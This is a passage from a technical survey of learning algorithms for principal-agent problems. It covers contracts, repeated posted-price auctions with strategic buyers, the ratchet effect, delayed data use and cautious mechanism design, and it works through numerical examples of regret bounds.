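In Bollini and colleagues' model, the principal can make threats because she commits to her policy in advance. In the example, the state at step 2 shows whether step 1 succeeded, so she needs no memory to carry out the threat. If the paths after success and failure later met in the same state, she would have to remember which one the agent had taken. Bollini and colleagues show that policies based only on the current state and step can earn less than policies that use the history, and that even approximating the best of these simpler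 policies is NP-hard. Surprisingly, it is easier to find a near-optimal policy that uses the history.

Their method replaces the history with one number, the total future reward that the principal has promised the agent. For each state and promise, a table records the most she can still earn. These values form the upper edge of an inducible value set, with v_A as the promise. Because the table uses a grid of promises, the resulting policy is only approximately incentive compatible, and the agent may gain up to ε by disobeying. To repair this, the principal replaces each payment p with (1 − √ε)p + √ε·r, where r is her own reward from the same outcome. This gives the agent a small share of what she earns, so any deviation that still benefits him cannot reduce her reward much. The repair lowers her total reward by at most (H + 1)√ε. Keeping that loss below 0.1 over ten steps requires an ε of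 about 0.00008.

Wu, Chen and colleagues define the optimum as the best payments the principal can commit to, but their recursion finds the best contract in each state separately, which is why Bollini and colleagues describe its result as a subgame-perfect solution. In the example, the recursion gives 1.0, while the optimum is 1.056. Regret measured against the recursion's value therefore leaves out what the principal could gain by committing to threats.

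In their learning results, the principal's regret depends on what she has to learn. If she can pay for the action itself, one-step regret is of order √T, because she only has to learn what each action costs the agent. If payments depend on outcomes, she also has to learn how each action affects the outcome probabilities, including actions she does not want the agent to take. Having him try every action gives regret of order T^(2/3), provided she already knows, for each action, a contract that induces it.

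If the principal knows the agent's costs, she can again achieve √T regret. Suppose that effort costs him 0.2 and she pays a bonus for success. She uses binary search to find the bonus at which he starts to work, which takes few rounds because she sees his action after each one. If that bonus is 0.5, effort must raise the chance of success by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If she did not know the cost, she could not distinguish this case from one in which effort costs 0.1 and raises the chance of success by 0.2, because he would also start to work at 0.5.

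When the process has many steps, the principal varies the contract at one step and keeps the later ones fixed, so the agent's future reward does not change during the search. If she knows his costs, the regret is again Õ(√T). One version is fast to compute, but its bound has a factor of λ^(1−H), where λ measures how clearly each action shows in the next state. With λ = 0.5 and H = 10 steps, this factor is 512. The other version avoids the factor but has no efficient algorithm. Both assume that each agent takes part in only one episode, so he has no reason to mislead the principal to gain in later ones.

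### Hidden types that last

None of these three contract models includes an agent with a lasting hidden type. Wu, Chen and colleagues let the principal see the agent's type, arguing that many platforms hold a lot of data about their users. Hidden types make contract learning hard even in one-round problems, where *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports nearly linear regret for general bounded contracts.

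A lasting type would also enlarge the inducible value sets. An agent who lied about his type at the first step would value later promises differently from the agent they were meant for, so the principal would have to track what each promise is worth to every type. With ten types and a grid of 100 values for each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations for every state and step.

Some newer work, such as *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), moves in this direction. In that paper, the agent plans with different transition probabilities from the principal's, and the principal has to infer them to design her contracts. His beliefs act much like a type. Suppose effort costs him 0.2 and raises the chance of success by 0.4, but he thinks it raises it by 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 is then enough to cover his cost, while an agent with correct beliefs would need 0.5.

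*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) considers several agents of different types who act in a shared multi-step environment and can reject contracts. The principal learns linear contracts, which pay each agent a fixed share of the outcome, by repeatedly adjusting the shares to improve her objective. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) studies regret when the principal does not know the agents' types, but only in single-round interactions.

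## Forward-looking agents who manipulate what the principal learns

Most results so far assume that an agent leaves before the principal can use what she learned from him, or that he cooperates while she learns. An agent who keeps coming back may accept a loss now so that she learns something false and treats him better later. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of a bakery that buys milk every day. If the bakery bids too little for several days, it goes without milk, but the producer may then lower the price. In a strategic MDP, by contrast, an agent distorts a signal only to benefit in the same step.

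The problem arises in online advertising. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that many ad auctions attract a single bidder, who may want thousands of ad views a day from the same seller. The seller's revenue then depends entirely on the minimum price she sets, and she learns what to charge from the bidder's past decisions.

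### A repeated sale

Suppose a seller offers a buyer one item a day and can charge either 0.8 or 0.4. The item is worth 1 to the buyer every day, but the seller thinks it may be worth only 0.5 to him. She charges 0.8 on the first day. If he buys, she keeps that price. If he refuses, she concludes that his value is below 0.8 and charges 0.4 from then on.

An honest buyer gains 0.2 every day, while a buyer who refuses on the first day gains nothing that day and 0.6 on every later day. Let the discount factor γ be the fraction of a gain's worth that he still assigns to it if it comes a day later. Over infinitely many days, honesty is worth 0.2/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 0.6γ/(1 − γ), so he refuses whenever γ is above 1/3. Over 100 days the seller then earns 39.6 instead of 80. She also learns nothing from the refusal, since a buyer with a value of 0.5 would refuse too.

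Faster learning makes manipulation a worse problem. Amin and colleagues consider a buyer who accepts only very low prices. Any standard learning algorithm will eventually offer him those prices, and algorithms with lower regret will do so sooner.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. The usual example is a factory manager in a planned economy who holds back production because the planners would respond to a good year by raising his target. The effect is strongest when the agent's type persists, as the factory's capacity does, because one honest answer then reveals his type for all later periods.

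*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) models an agent with a fixed type who commits to a learning algorithm, while the principal adapts her policy to his behaviour. If he uses one of many standard algorithms, he reveals enough for her to eventually extract his entire surplus.

In much of the economic literature on the ratchet effect, the principal cannot promise to ignore what she learns. In the learning models here, she can, because she announces her whole algorithm in advance and keeps to it. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the agent also has a new type each round, so one report reveals little about his later types. However, his reward function V stays the same, and he may misreport to stop her from learning it.

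### Strategic regret

Ordinary regret takes the buyer's answers as given. In the example, he refused a price of 0.8 and accepted 0.4, so the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.4. That price would have earned 40 over 100 days, and the seller's regret is only 0.4.

Amin and colleagues therefore compare her revenue with what she would have earned from a truthful buyer. Let v be the buyer's value, which may vary from round to round, and let p* be the price that maximises p·Pr(v ≥ p). Strategic regret over T rounds is

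T·p*·Pr(v ≥ p*) − (her expected revenue when the buyer responds to her algorithm in the way that is best for him).

The buyer knows the seller's algorithm and the distribution of his own values. With only two prices available, p* in the example is 0.8, and the strategic regret over 100 days is 80 − 39.6 = 40.4.

### How the buyer's patience affects regret

The bounds depend on the buyer's horizon, T_γ = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which is about 1/(1 − γ) when T is large, or 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

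For a buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm called Monotone. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) after every refusal. With a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. By refusing, the buyer gives up today's gain, v − p, and saves at most about T_γ·p/√T later. Once the price is far enough below his value, he accepts it and keeps accepting it. The table shows this gap for v = 0.5 and a million rounds, where a truthful buyer would pay 500,000 in total.

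| γ | T_γ | Price he holds out for, as a share of v | Seller's loss is at most about | Loss no algorithm can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 99% | 5,800 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91% | 46,000 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 250,000 | 83 |

In general, Monotone's strategic regret is at most of order T_γ√T. The seller doesn't need to know γ to run it.

If the buyer's value varies, the seller can use an algorithm called Phased, which works in phases that double in length. In each phase, she first tries every price on a fixed list, then charges the highest-earning one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie during that later part, because she ignores his answers there. Lying during the trials can help him, but longer trials discourage it, because he has to give up more purchases to mislead her. Longer trials also improve her estimates.

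Phased has a strategic regret of Õ(T^α + T_γ^(1/α)), where the seller chooses α between 0 and 1. With a million rounds and T_γ = 10, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 for α = 1/2, but 32 and 10,000 for α = 1/4. Shorter trials reduce the first term but leave the seller more exposed to a patient buyer.

The last column of the table comes from a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. To prove this, Amin and colleagues turn the repeated game into a single sale. They pick a round at random, giving round t a weight proportional to γ^(t−1), and use its price and outcome. The buyer already plays optimally in the repeated game, so he can't gain by imitating a buyer with a different value, and reporting his true value is therefore also optimal in the single sale. But in a single sale, a seller who doesn't know v must earn well below v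 from some buyer, and multiplying that shortfall by T_γ gives the bound.

If the buyer does not discount, T_γ = T, so the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. She could still learn his values by posting random prices, since he would then have no reason to lie, but she could not profit from what she learned.

Later work has nearly closed the gap between the bounds. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Monotone can achieve regret below order √T. It also gives an algorithm that deters the buyer from refusing prices below his value and keeps regret within a factor of log T of the lower bound. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) achieve regret of log T + T_γ log T_γ, up to a constant factor, for fixed values, and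 Õ(√T + T_γ) for random values under some conditions on demand. In both bounds, the buyer's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

All these results assume that the seller doesn't discount future revenue. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) defends this assumption by arguing that sellers of advertising are far more willing to wait for revenue than buyers are to wait for goods. The argument is weaker for shareholders and a chief executive, because the executive may plan as far ahead as the shareholders do.

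### Is the myopic benchmark the right one?

Strategic regret compares the principal with someone who knows everything but faces a myopic agent. A principal facing a forward-looking agent can earn more than this benchmark. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.2 or 1 with equal odds each day. The best price for a myopic buyer is 1, which sells on half the days and earns 0.5 a day. Suppose instead that the seller charges 0.55 until the buyer refuses, and 1 for ever after. When his value is 0.2, buying costs him 0.35, but it preserves an expected gain of 0.05 on every later day, worth 0.05γ/(1 − γ) in total, or 0.45 when γ = 0.9. He therefore buys every day, the seller earns 0.55 a day, and her strategic regret is negative.

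Amin and colleagues also note that a seller can use such promises to get a buyer to pay more than an item is worth to him. But if his value is fixed at v, no seller can earn more than v per round, so their benchmark for that case is the highest possible.

Wu and colleagues call their benchmark "more modest". Finding the true optimum would require searching every algorithm the principal could announce, which is usually intractable. They also argue that the benchmark makes sense because their method leads the agent to act almost myopically. That is reasonable for judging their method, but a principal who makes her agent myopic also gives up what she could earn through promises. Low strategic regret therefore does not show that she earns close to the most she could from a patient agent.

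The benchmark can also be too low when the agent is still learning. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* shows that a principal can sometimes do much better than the best-response value if the agent favours whatever has worked best on average so far. If he uses a stricter kind of learning, in which he would not gain by consistently replacing one action with another, her advantage disappears as T grows.

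### Delaying the use of data

If an agent lies to influence later policies, the principal can make lying less attractive by waiting before she uses his answers. Wu and colleagues show that if nothing from round t affects her mechanisms until round t + ℓ + 1, the agent behaves almost myopically in round t.

To see why, compare a lie in round t with the report that pays best in that round. The mechanisms in the next ℓ rounds are the same either way, so he can behave in the same way in those rounds and earn the same rewards. From round t + ℓ + 1 onwards, the lie may help him. If his rewards lie between −B and B, it can raise each of them by at most 2B. Seen from round t, the total gain is at most

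2B(γ^(ℓ+1) + γ^(ℓ+2) + …) = 2Bγ^(ℓ+1)/(1 − γ),

which is below 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ), the bound that Wu and colleagues state. He will not give up more than this in round t by misreporting his type, and the same limit applies to his hidden action.

For B = 1 and a gain below 0.001, ℓ must be 94 when γ = 0.9, 1,215 when γ = 0.99 and 14,502 when γ = 0.999. Reducing the permitted gain adds little to ℓ. At γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.0001 raises it from 94 to 116.

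Even with the bound on his gain from lying, the agent may choose the wrong row of the mechanism if two rows are worth almost the same to him. The principal can prevent this by making the honest choice better for him by more than the bound. In the tutor's first example, when γ = 0.9 and the delay is 66 rounds, the pupil gains less than 0.02 from lying, so a gap of 0.02 between p and q is enough.

In the repeated sale, the seller could charge 0.8 for another ℓ days whatever the buyer answers on the first day. Refusing on the first day costs the buyer 0.2 and gains him 0.4 a day from day ℓ + 2. He answers honestly if 0.4γ^(ℓ+1)/(1 − γ) is below 0.2, which requires ℓ to be at least 28 for γ = 0.9 and at least 527 for γ = 0.99. If his value is really 0.5, the delay costs the seller 0.4 a day in lost sales, which totals about 11 over 28 days and 211 over 527 days.

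### Two ways to wait

Wu and colleagues use two methods to fill the waiting rounds. In one, the principal announces a dummy mechanism that draws every action with equal probability, whatever the agent reports. The agent can't gain by lying in these rounds, but the principal may earn little. In the other, she repeats the mechanism from round t, which is better when that mechanism already earns a good reward. However, she must not use the reports from the repeated rounds straight away, because they would not have had the same delay.

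Either method is practical if the principal needs few answers. With 20 answers and γ = 0.9, waiting 94 rounds after each answer takes 1,880 rounds in total. Wu and colleagues estimate the agent's preferences by a form of binary search, so the number of answers grows only as a power of log T, and the waiting does not change their √T bound.

Haghtalab and colleagues show how a seller can earn money while she waits. Their buyer has a fixed value between 0 and 1. The seller first charges 0.5. If he buys, she concludes only that his value is at least 0.25, and if he refuses, only that it is at most 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.25 in case he is lying. She then charges a price just below the remaining range, which he will accept, for T_γ log(T_γ/0.25) rounds, or 37 rounds when T_γ = 10. Each later test price cuts the range by a quarter and requires a smaller margin and a longer wait. But her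 safe price also moves closer to his value, so she loses less revenue in each waiting round.

The same paper treats delay as a general way to turn a problem with a forward-looking agent into one with a myopic agent who makes small errors. The principal then needs an algorithm that tolerates those errors. The principal can add a delay of D rounds to any such algorithm simply by running D copies in turn, but this can multiply the regret by D.

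The principal must also choose the delay without knowing how patient the agent is. She could set ℓ to (log T)², which eventually exceeds what any fixed γ requires. With a million rounds, ℓ is 191, which is more than enough for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, however, the bound on the agent's gain is about 29, which is too large to offer any protection. Haghtalab and colleagues instead run several searches side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Searches with a long enough delay give correct ranges for the buyer's value, and the seller chooses a price that lies in the ranges of as many long-delay searches as possible.

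A principal who explores first and then fixes her policy faces a similar problem. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, an ICLR 2026 paper, finds that such a principal can overcome her information rent, the loss caused by the agent's better information, if the agent is myopic. The result is "more nuanced" if he looks ahead. The delay bound suggests one reason for the difference. The agent's early answers affect him only much later, but his last answers before she commits affect him almost at once and for the rest of the game. She could ignore those last answers or add a waiting period before she commits.

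### Fewer updates and secret sampling

Wu and colleagues took the idea of delay from *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020), which studies second-price auctions. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the higher of the second-highest bid and the seller's reserve price. The seller learns a separate reserve price for each buyer. Her algorithm, CORP, divides time into episodes that double in length and updates its estimates only when a new episode begins. A bid near the end of an episode can still affect prices soon afterwards, but such bids are a small share of a long episode.

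CORP also learns only from who won each auction and ignores the size of the bids. A buyer who bids 0.6 for something worth 0.7 to him changes her data only if this makes him lose. With N buyers and d features that describe each item, the regret is of order

Nd( log(Td) log T + log²T/log²(1/γ) ).

The last term is the loss caused by the buyers' strategic behaviour. It is about 110 times as large for γ = 0.99 as for γ = 0.9. This result requires the seller to know how random noise affects the buyers' values.

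Huh and Kandasamy's Sparse Update Mechanism uses secrecy instead of delay. The seller learns only from rounds that she selects at random and keeps secret, so each bid has little influence on average. With probability ε, she also posts a random price. If this price is uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v who bids b < v misses every purchase at a price between b and v, losing (v − b)²/2 on average. With ε = 0.1, bidding 0.2 too low costs him an average of 0.002 a round.

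The regret consists of a loss of order εT and a term that grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The √T term contains the factor √(γ/(1 − γ)), which rises only from 3 to about 10 as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. It also contains ε^(−5/2), so it grows large when ε is small. The guarantee covers several buyers at once and holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no buyer can gain by changing only his own strategy. Earlier guarantees covered buyers who each maximise their own gain, which may correspond to only some of these equilibria.

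### Auctions with several phases

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design* (2022) extends the problem to an MDP in which each episode is a sequence of auctions. The result of one auction can change the state for the next. For example, someone who has just seen an advertisement may be less valuable to the same advertiser an hour later.

An advertiser may bid low without trying to mislead the seller. Suppose he values a view at 0.5, but winning it would reduce his expected gain in the next phase by 0.3. His best bid is then 0.2, even if the seller never learns anything. If she treats the bid as his value for the view, she will underestimate that value. She therefore has to separate the bid's effect on the next state from its effect on her later policy. A delay removes only the second effect.

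The delay bound extends to this case if the seller keeps her policy fixed within each episode. Suppose a bidder discounts by γ from one episode to the next and receives a payoff between −B and B in each of the H steps. If the seller waits ℓ episodes before using an episode's data, the bidder gains at most 2BHγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) from misleading her. With H = 10, B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a delay of 116 episodes keeps this gain below 0.001, compared with 94 rounds in the one-step problem. If she updates her policy only when the number of episodes has doubled, she makes about 20 updates in a million episodes, and the delays before them total about 2,300 episodes.

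### Agents who do not discount

When γ = 1, the bound on the gain from lying is infinite and no delay helps. An agent can then imitate another type for as long as the game lasts. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas while a poacher chooses one to attack. Their payoffs are:

| Patrol, attack | Ranger | Poacher of type A | Poacher of type B |
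|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1, area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2, area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a type A poacher, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 with probability 3/4. He then expects 0 from either area, and she earns 0.5 if he attacks area 1. Against type B, she patrols each area half the time and earns 0. If a type A poacher behaves like type B throughout, she learns to patrol each area half the time. He then attacks area 1 and earns 1 instead of 0, while she earns 0 instead of 0.5.

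She can prevent this by shifting the patrol very slightly towards area 1 when a poacher behaves like type B, so that a true type B prefers area 2. Her reward from type B falls from 0 to −0.005. To imitate him, a type A poacher would also have to attack area 2, where he would earn −1/3, so he prefers to be honest. If the types are equally common, she earns 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 if she ignores the deception.

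Her plan is a mechanism in which the poacher's behaviour replaces a report. Gan and colleagues show that she can compute the best honest mechanism in polynomial time if she may randomise over strategies for each type. If she must fix one strategy for each type, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. In either case, she needs to know the possible types and how common they are.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) drops the restriction to a known list of types and lets the follower imitate any payoffs. In the paper's example, the leader earns 1 if she chooses the top row and the follower chooses the left column, and 0 otherwise. The left column gives the follower 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, and the right column gives him α in either row.

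If α = 0.1, the agent chooses left as long as the principal plays the top row with probability at most 0.9. She therefore plays it with probability 0.9, which gives her 0.9 and him 0.1. If he instead behaves as though α were 0.99, she learns to play the top row with probability 0.01, which gives her 0.01 and him 0.99.

Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can compute his best deception in polynomial time. The only limit is that the leader must earn at least what she could guarantee herself against a follower trying to hurt her, which is zero in this example. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) finds a similar weakness when a principal pays an agent to choose among options but cannot see his rewards. The agent can act as if his rewards were different to extract larger payments, and she cannot stop him, although his extra gain is finite.

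A seller with several patient buyers can also set each buyer's reserve price from the other buyers' bids, a method by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh that Golrezaei and colleagues describe. A buyer then cannot lower his own reserve price by bidding less, and the seller earns nearly as much as she would if she knew the distribution of values. The method requires that all buyers' values come from the same distribution, since otherwise the seller may learn little from the other bids about what a buyer would pay.

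## Choosing mechanisms while incentive constraints are only estimated

To learn how each type weighs the principal's actions against one another, Wu and colleagues use sector tests, a form of binary search. The principal announces trial mechanisms, and the agents' reports show which options they prefer, which narrows the range of plausible preferences. The estimates are very accurate but never exact, so the principal has to choose a mechanism without knowing exactly which ones are incentive compatible.

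### How a small error changes a report

Give the tutor a third sheet, on statistics. The two types of pupil are still equally common, and the rewards are:

| Sheet | Pupil of type 1 | Pupil of type 2 | Tutor, with type 1 | Tutor, with type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistics | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the tutor knows these numbers, her best policy is to set statistics when a pupil reports type 1. When a pupil reports type 2, she sets algebra with probability q = 0.6 and geometry otherwise. A type 1 pupil expects 0.6 from either report, so he gains nothing by lying. The tutor's expected utility is ½ + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8.

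Now suppose she overestimates the value of statistics to type 1 by 0.01 and raises q to 0.61. A type 1 pupil gains 0.01 by claiming to be type 2, so he does, and her reward drops by 0.3 to 0.5. If she instead underestimates the value by 0.01 and sets q to 0.59, he stays honest and her reward drops by only 0.005, to 0.795.

More accurate estimates don't solve this. If her error is equally likely to go either way, she loses about 0.15 a round on average, even when the error is one part in a billion. The example is not unusual, because whenever the incentive constraints reduce the principal's payoff, at least one of them holds with equality at her best mechanism. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) point out in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that contracts have the same problem, since the agent's best response can make expected profit discontinuous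 in the payments.

### Mechanisms that are safe for every plausible preference

Wu and colleagues describe each type's preferences by a vector v with one entry per action. They subtract the average and scale the vector to length 1, since neither step affects what the agent chooses. The confidence set contains all vectors within a small distance r of the estimates. The principal keeps a mechanism only if, for every vector in this set and every pair of different types θ and θ′,

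Σₓ v(θ, x) π(θ, x) ≥ Σₓ v(θ, x) π(θ′, x) + m,

where m is a small margin.

One test for each pair of types is enough to cover the infinitely many vectors in the set. Moving v by a distance r changes the advantage of honesty by at most r times the distance between the two rows. The mechanism is therefore safe if, for every pair, honesty beats the lie under the estimated preferences by at least m plus that amount.

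In the tutor's problem, suppose statistics is worth between 0.58 and 0.62 to type 1 and the margin is 0.01. The tutor can then set q to at most 0.57, which earns her 0.785. If she were optimistic about the constraint, she would set q to 0.62 and earn 0.5.

This caution reduces the principal's reward only slightly when m and r are small. If honesty beats every lie by at least s under some mechanism, the principal can mix a share m/s of that mechanism into her best one. Honesty then beats every lie by at least m, and she loses at most a share m/s of the difference between her rewards from the two mechanisms. Wu and colleagues use linear programming duality to reach a similar conclusion. They set both r and m to n^(−40), where n is the number of times the principal will later update her mechanism, and show that her loss per round is at most a constant times 1/n³ for large n.

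The margin must also exceed whatever a forward-looking agent could gain in later rounds by lying now. Delay limits this gain for every lie, so a slightly larger margin rules out all of them. An agent who is still learning is harder to handle, because his mistakes may be small only on average. If his average loss from them is δ per round, he can make mistakes as large as the margin m in a share δ/m of the rounds. The principal's loss is then of order m + δ/m, which is smallest at m = √δ. This agrees with *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, where her guaranteed loss per round is of order the square root of the agent's average regret.

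### Earlier uses of the same idea

Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, apply the same caution to a platform that recommends content to its users. The platform sees the quality of each item but does not know how quality is distributed, and it wants users to follow its recommendations. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate distributions and uses a recommendation rule that users would do best to follow under all of them. The platform loses at most an amount proportional to the size of the set by being this cautious. The set shrinks at about 1/√t after t rounds, so the losses over T rounds add up to regret of order √(T log T).

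The platform sees the quality of every item regardless of what it recommends, so it doesn't need to explore. The learner in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) does need to. It first chooses randomly among actions it knows to be safe, and then takes the most promising action that is safe for every parameter in its confidence set. According to the paper, this conservative choice can add to the regret.

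*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) takes a different approach despite its similar name. Its algorithm uses favourable estimates of both the reward and the constraint, and controls violations through a running penalty. This suits incentive constraints less well than budgets, because a small overspend does little harm, but even a tiny violation of an incentive constraint can change an agent's report.

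The principal in Wu and colleagues' model gets unusually good feedback, because reports reveal preferences so quickly that she only needs to estimate the constraints once. The receiver in *Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* (2023) wants information from several senders but observes only her own utility. With this feedback, no algorithm can both avoid all violations of the incentive constraints and keep regret below order T. For any α between 1/2 and 1, the receiver can have regret of order T^α with total violations of about T^(1−α/2), and no algorithm can improve on this trade-off. Wu and colleagues' method also violates the constraints, since its sector tests use mechanisms that are not incentive compatible, but these tests take up a small share of the rounds when T is large.

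### Learning the reward with LinUCB

Once the safe set is fixed, the principal still has to learn which safe mechanism gives her the highest expected reward. In the tutor example, her expected reward is half the sum of the geometry and statistics entries in the row for type 1 and the algebra entry in the row for type 2. In general, it is the sum of all entries π(θ, x), each weighted by f(θ)U(θ, x).

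This formula holds only while each type chooses its own row. At q = 0.61 it predicts a reward of 0.805, but type 1 switches rows and the tutor earns 0.5. So staying in the safe set also keeps her regression valid.

She estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty selects one solution, whereas ordinary least squares has no unique solution here because every row sums to 1. For example, raising all the weights in one row by 0.1 and lowering all those in another by 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged.

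LinUCB is short for "linear upper confidence bound". At each update, the algorithm forms a confidence set of weights around the ridge estimate. This set gives a narrow range of rewards for mechanisms similar to those already tried. The algorithm then picks the safe mechanism with the highest reward under any weights in the set. For example, if one mechanism is estimated to earn 0.70 ± 0.02 and another 0.66 ± 0.10, the principal chooses the second because it could earn 0.76, while the first could earn at most 0.72.

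The size of the confidence set depends on B, the bound on rewards, so the principal has to know such a bound. The regression uses only the announced mechanism and the reward, although she sees the report and her own action too. She could use these to directly estimate the reward from each action after each report, which might reduce the noise.

Choosing the most optimistic mechanism can be computationally hard. The weights and the mechanism vary together, so the problem is no longer a linear programme, and problems of this form are NP-hard in general. The theorem below concerns the number of rounds, not computing time.

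### The timetable

Suppose that the principal knows T. Her delay ℓ is (log n)², and she rounds log n up to a whole number throughout.

1. She runs sector tests for (log n)⁶ rounds and computes the safe set, which stays fixed from then on.
2. She announces the dummy mechanism, which ignores reports, for ℓ rounds. An agent who lied near the end of the tests therefore has to wait before he can benefit.
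3. She goes through n blocks of ℓ + 1 rounds. At the start of each block she computes a new mechanism, which she keeps for the whole block. Only the reward from the first round of the block enters her regression, because later ones would not have the full delay.
4. She uses any mechanism in the few rounds left over.

The formulas give the following schedules:

| Total rounds | Estimation rounds | Dummy rounds | Blocks | Rounds per block |
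|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 531,441 | 81 | 5,712 | 82 |
| 1 billion | 16.8 million | 256 | 3.8 million | 257 |

With a million rounds, the principal uses more than half of them for estimation and learns about her reward from fewer than 1% of them. With a billion rounds, she uses less than 2% for estimation.

### How the regret adds up

The estimation and dummy rounds may earn her very little, but they add only about (log T)⁶ to the regret, which √T eventually exceeds. The loss from caution is negligible for large n. Most of the regret comes from learning the reward. LinUCB has regret of order √n · log n over the n rounds that supply data, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the table. The principal repeats each mechanism for a whole block, so she incurs each loss about (log n)² times. The total is of order √n (log n)³, and since n is less than T, Wu and colleagues obtain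 their main theorem, Theorem 3.3. For T above some threshold T₀,

expected regret ≤ C √T (log T)³.

The argument supports a slightly better bound. T is larger than n by a factor of about (log n)², so √n (log n)³ is about √T (log n)².

In its high-probability form, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ C′ ( √T (log T)³ + δ^(−1/10) (log(1/δ))² ).

Greater certainty adds little to the bound. The last term is about 34 for δ = 0.01 and about 5,300 for δ = 10^(−10), before multiplying by C′.

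If the principal does not know T, she uses the doubling trick, running the whole algorithm in episodes with n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, separated by dummy rounds. Each episode's regret is roughly √2 times the previous one's, so the last few episodes account for most of the total and the order of the bound does not change. The bound then holds for every T from 2 upwards, with a constant large enough to cover the early rounds.

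The practical drawback is that the principal starts estimating from scratch in every episode. She estimates for about 581,000 of the roughly 807,000 rounds in the first eleven episodes, and the twelfth begins with another 531,441 rounds of estimation. Estimation therefore takes about three quarters of the first million rounds.

 

### Is √T the best possible rate?

Wu and colleagues call their bound nearly optimal, but they prove no lower bound for their model. The √T lower bound comes from simpler problems. With only one type there are no incentive constraints, and the principal only has to learn which action has the highest average reward. If two actions differ by about 1/√T, she needs about T rounds to tell them apart, so she may lose about √T in total. Zu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for persuasion, even for algorithms that may sometimes make recommendations users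 would not want to follow.

The simple argument picks a hard problem after fixing T. In Theorem 3.3, C may depend on the problem, so the argument does not show that √T is necessary there. For a fixed problem with known constraints, the best mechanism is a corner of the set of allowed mechanisms. If no other corner is equally good, LinUCB's regret grows only like a power of log T.

### Constants and the size of T

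Even with C = 1, √T (log T)³ exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million. At a billion rounds, it is still 28% of T.

The threshold T₀ is a more serious limitation. The proof requires the margin n^(−40) to exceed the agent's gain from lying, which is at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ). The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, it holds only when n is above about 10^165. Wu and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of the sector tests only for an even larger n, with log n at least about 4^(d+3)/log(1/γ), where d is the number of actions. For three actions and γ = 0.9, the smallest such n has nearly 17,000 digits.

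These figures reflect the exponents chosen for the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. A margin of 1/√T would add only about √T to the total regret. Over a million rounds at γ = 0.9, a delay of 94 rounds would keep an agent's gain from lying smaller than that margin. A version with these settings might work at realistic scales, but the theorem does not cover it, and the paper reports no experiments.

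Wu and colleagues acknowledge that C and C′ grow exponentially with the dimension of the problem. They consider this unavoidable and cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues for a different setting, in which the principal offers contracts and hears no reports. For contracts with m possible outcomes, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a lower bound on regret of order T^(1−1/(m+2)), so keeping the average loss below 0.1 can take about 10^(m+2) rounds. This does not show that exponential growth is unavoidable when the principal hears reports, because reports make her constraints easy to learn.

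### What the assumptions exclude

The method requires a finite number of types with clearly different preferences. Adding the safety condition for type θ posing as θ′ to the one for θ′ posing as θ shows that the distance between their preference vectors, multiplied by the distance between their rows, must be at least 2m. Each row is a lottery, and two lotteries are never more than √2 apart, so the preference vectors must differ by at least √2 · m. No positive margin m works for a buyer whose value could be any number between 0 and 1, because some other possible buyer's preferences are always closer to his than √2 · m.

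Wu and colleagues leave continuous types and actions to future work. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* allows them, but its positive result is for a myopic agent.

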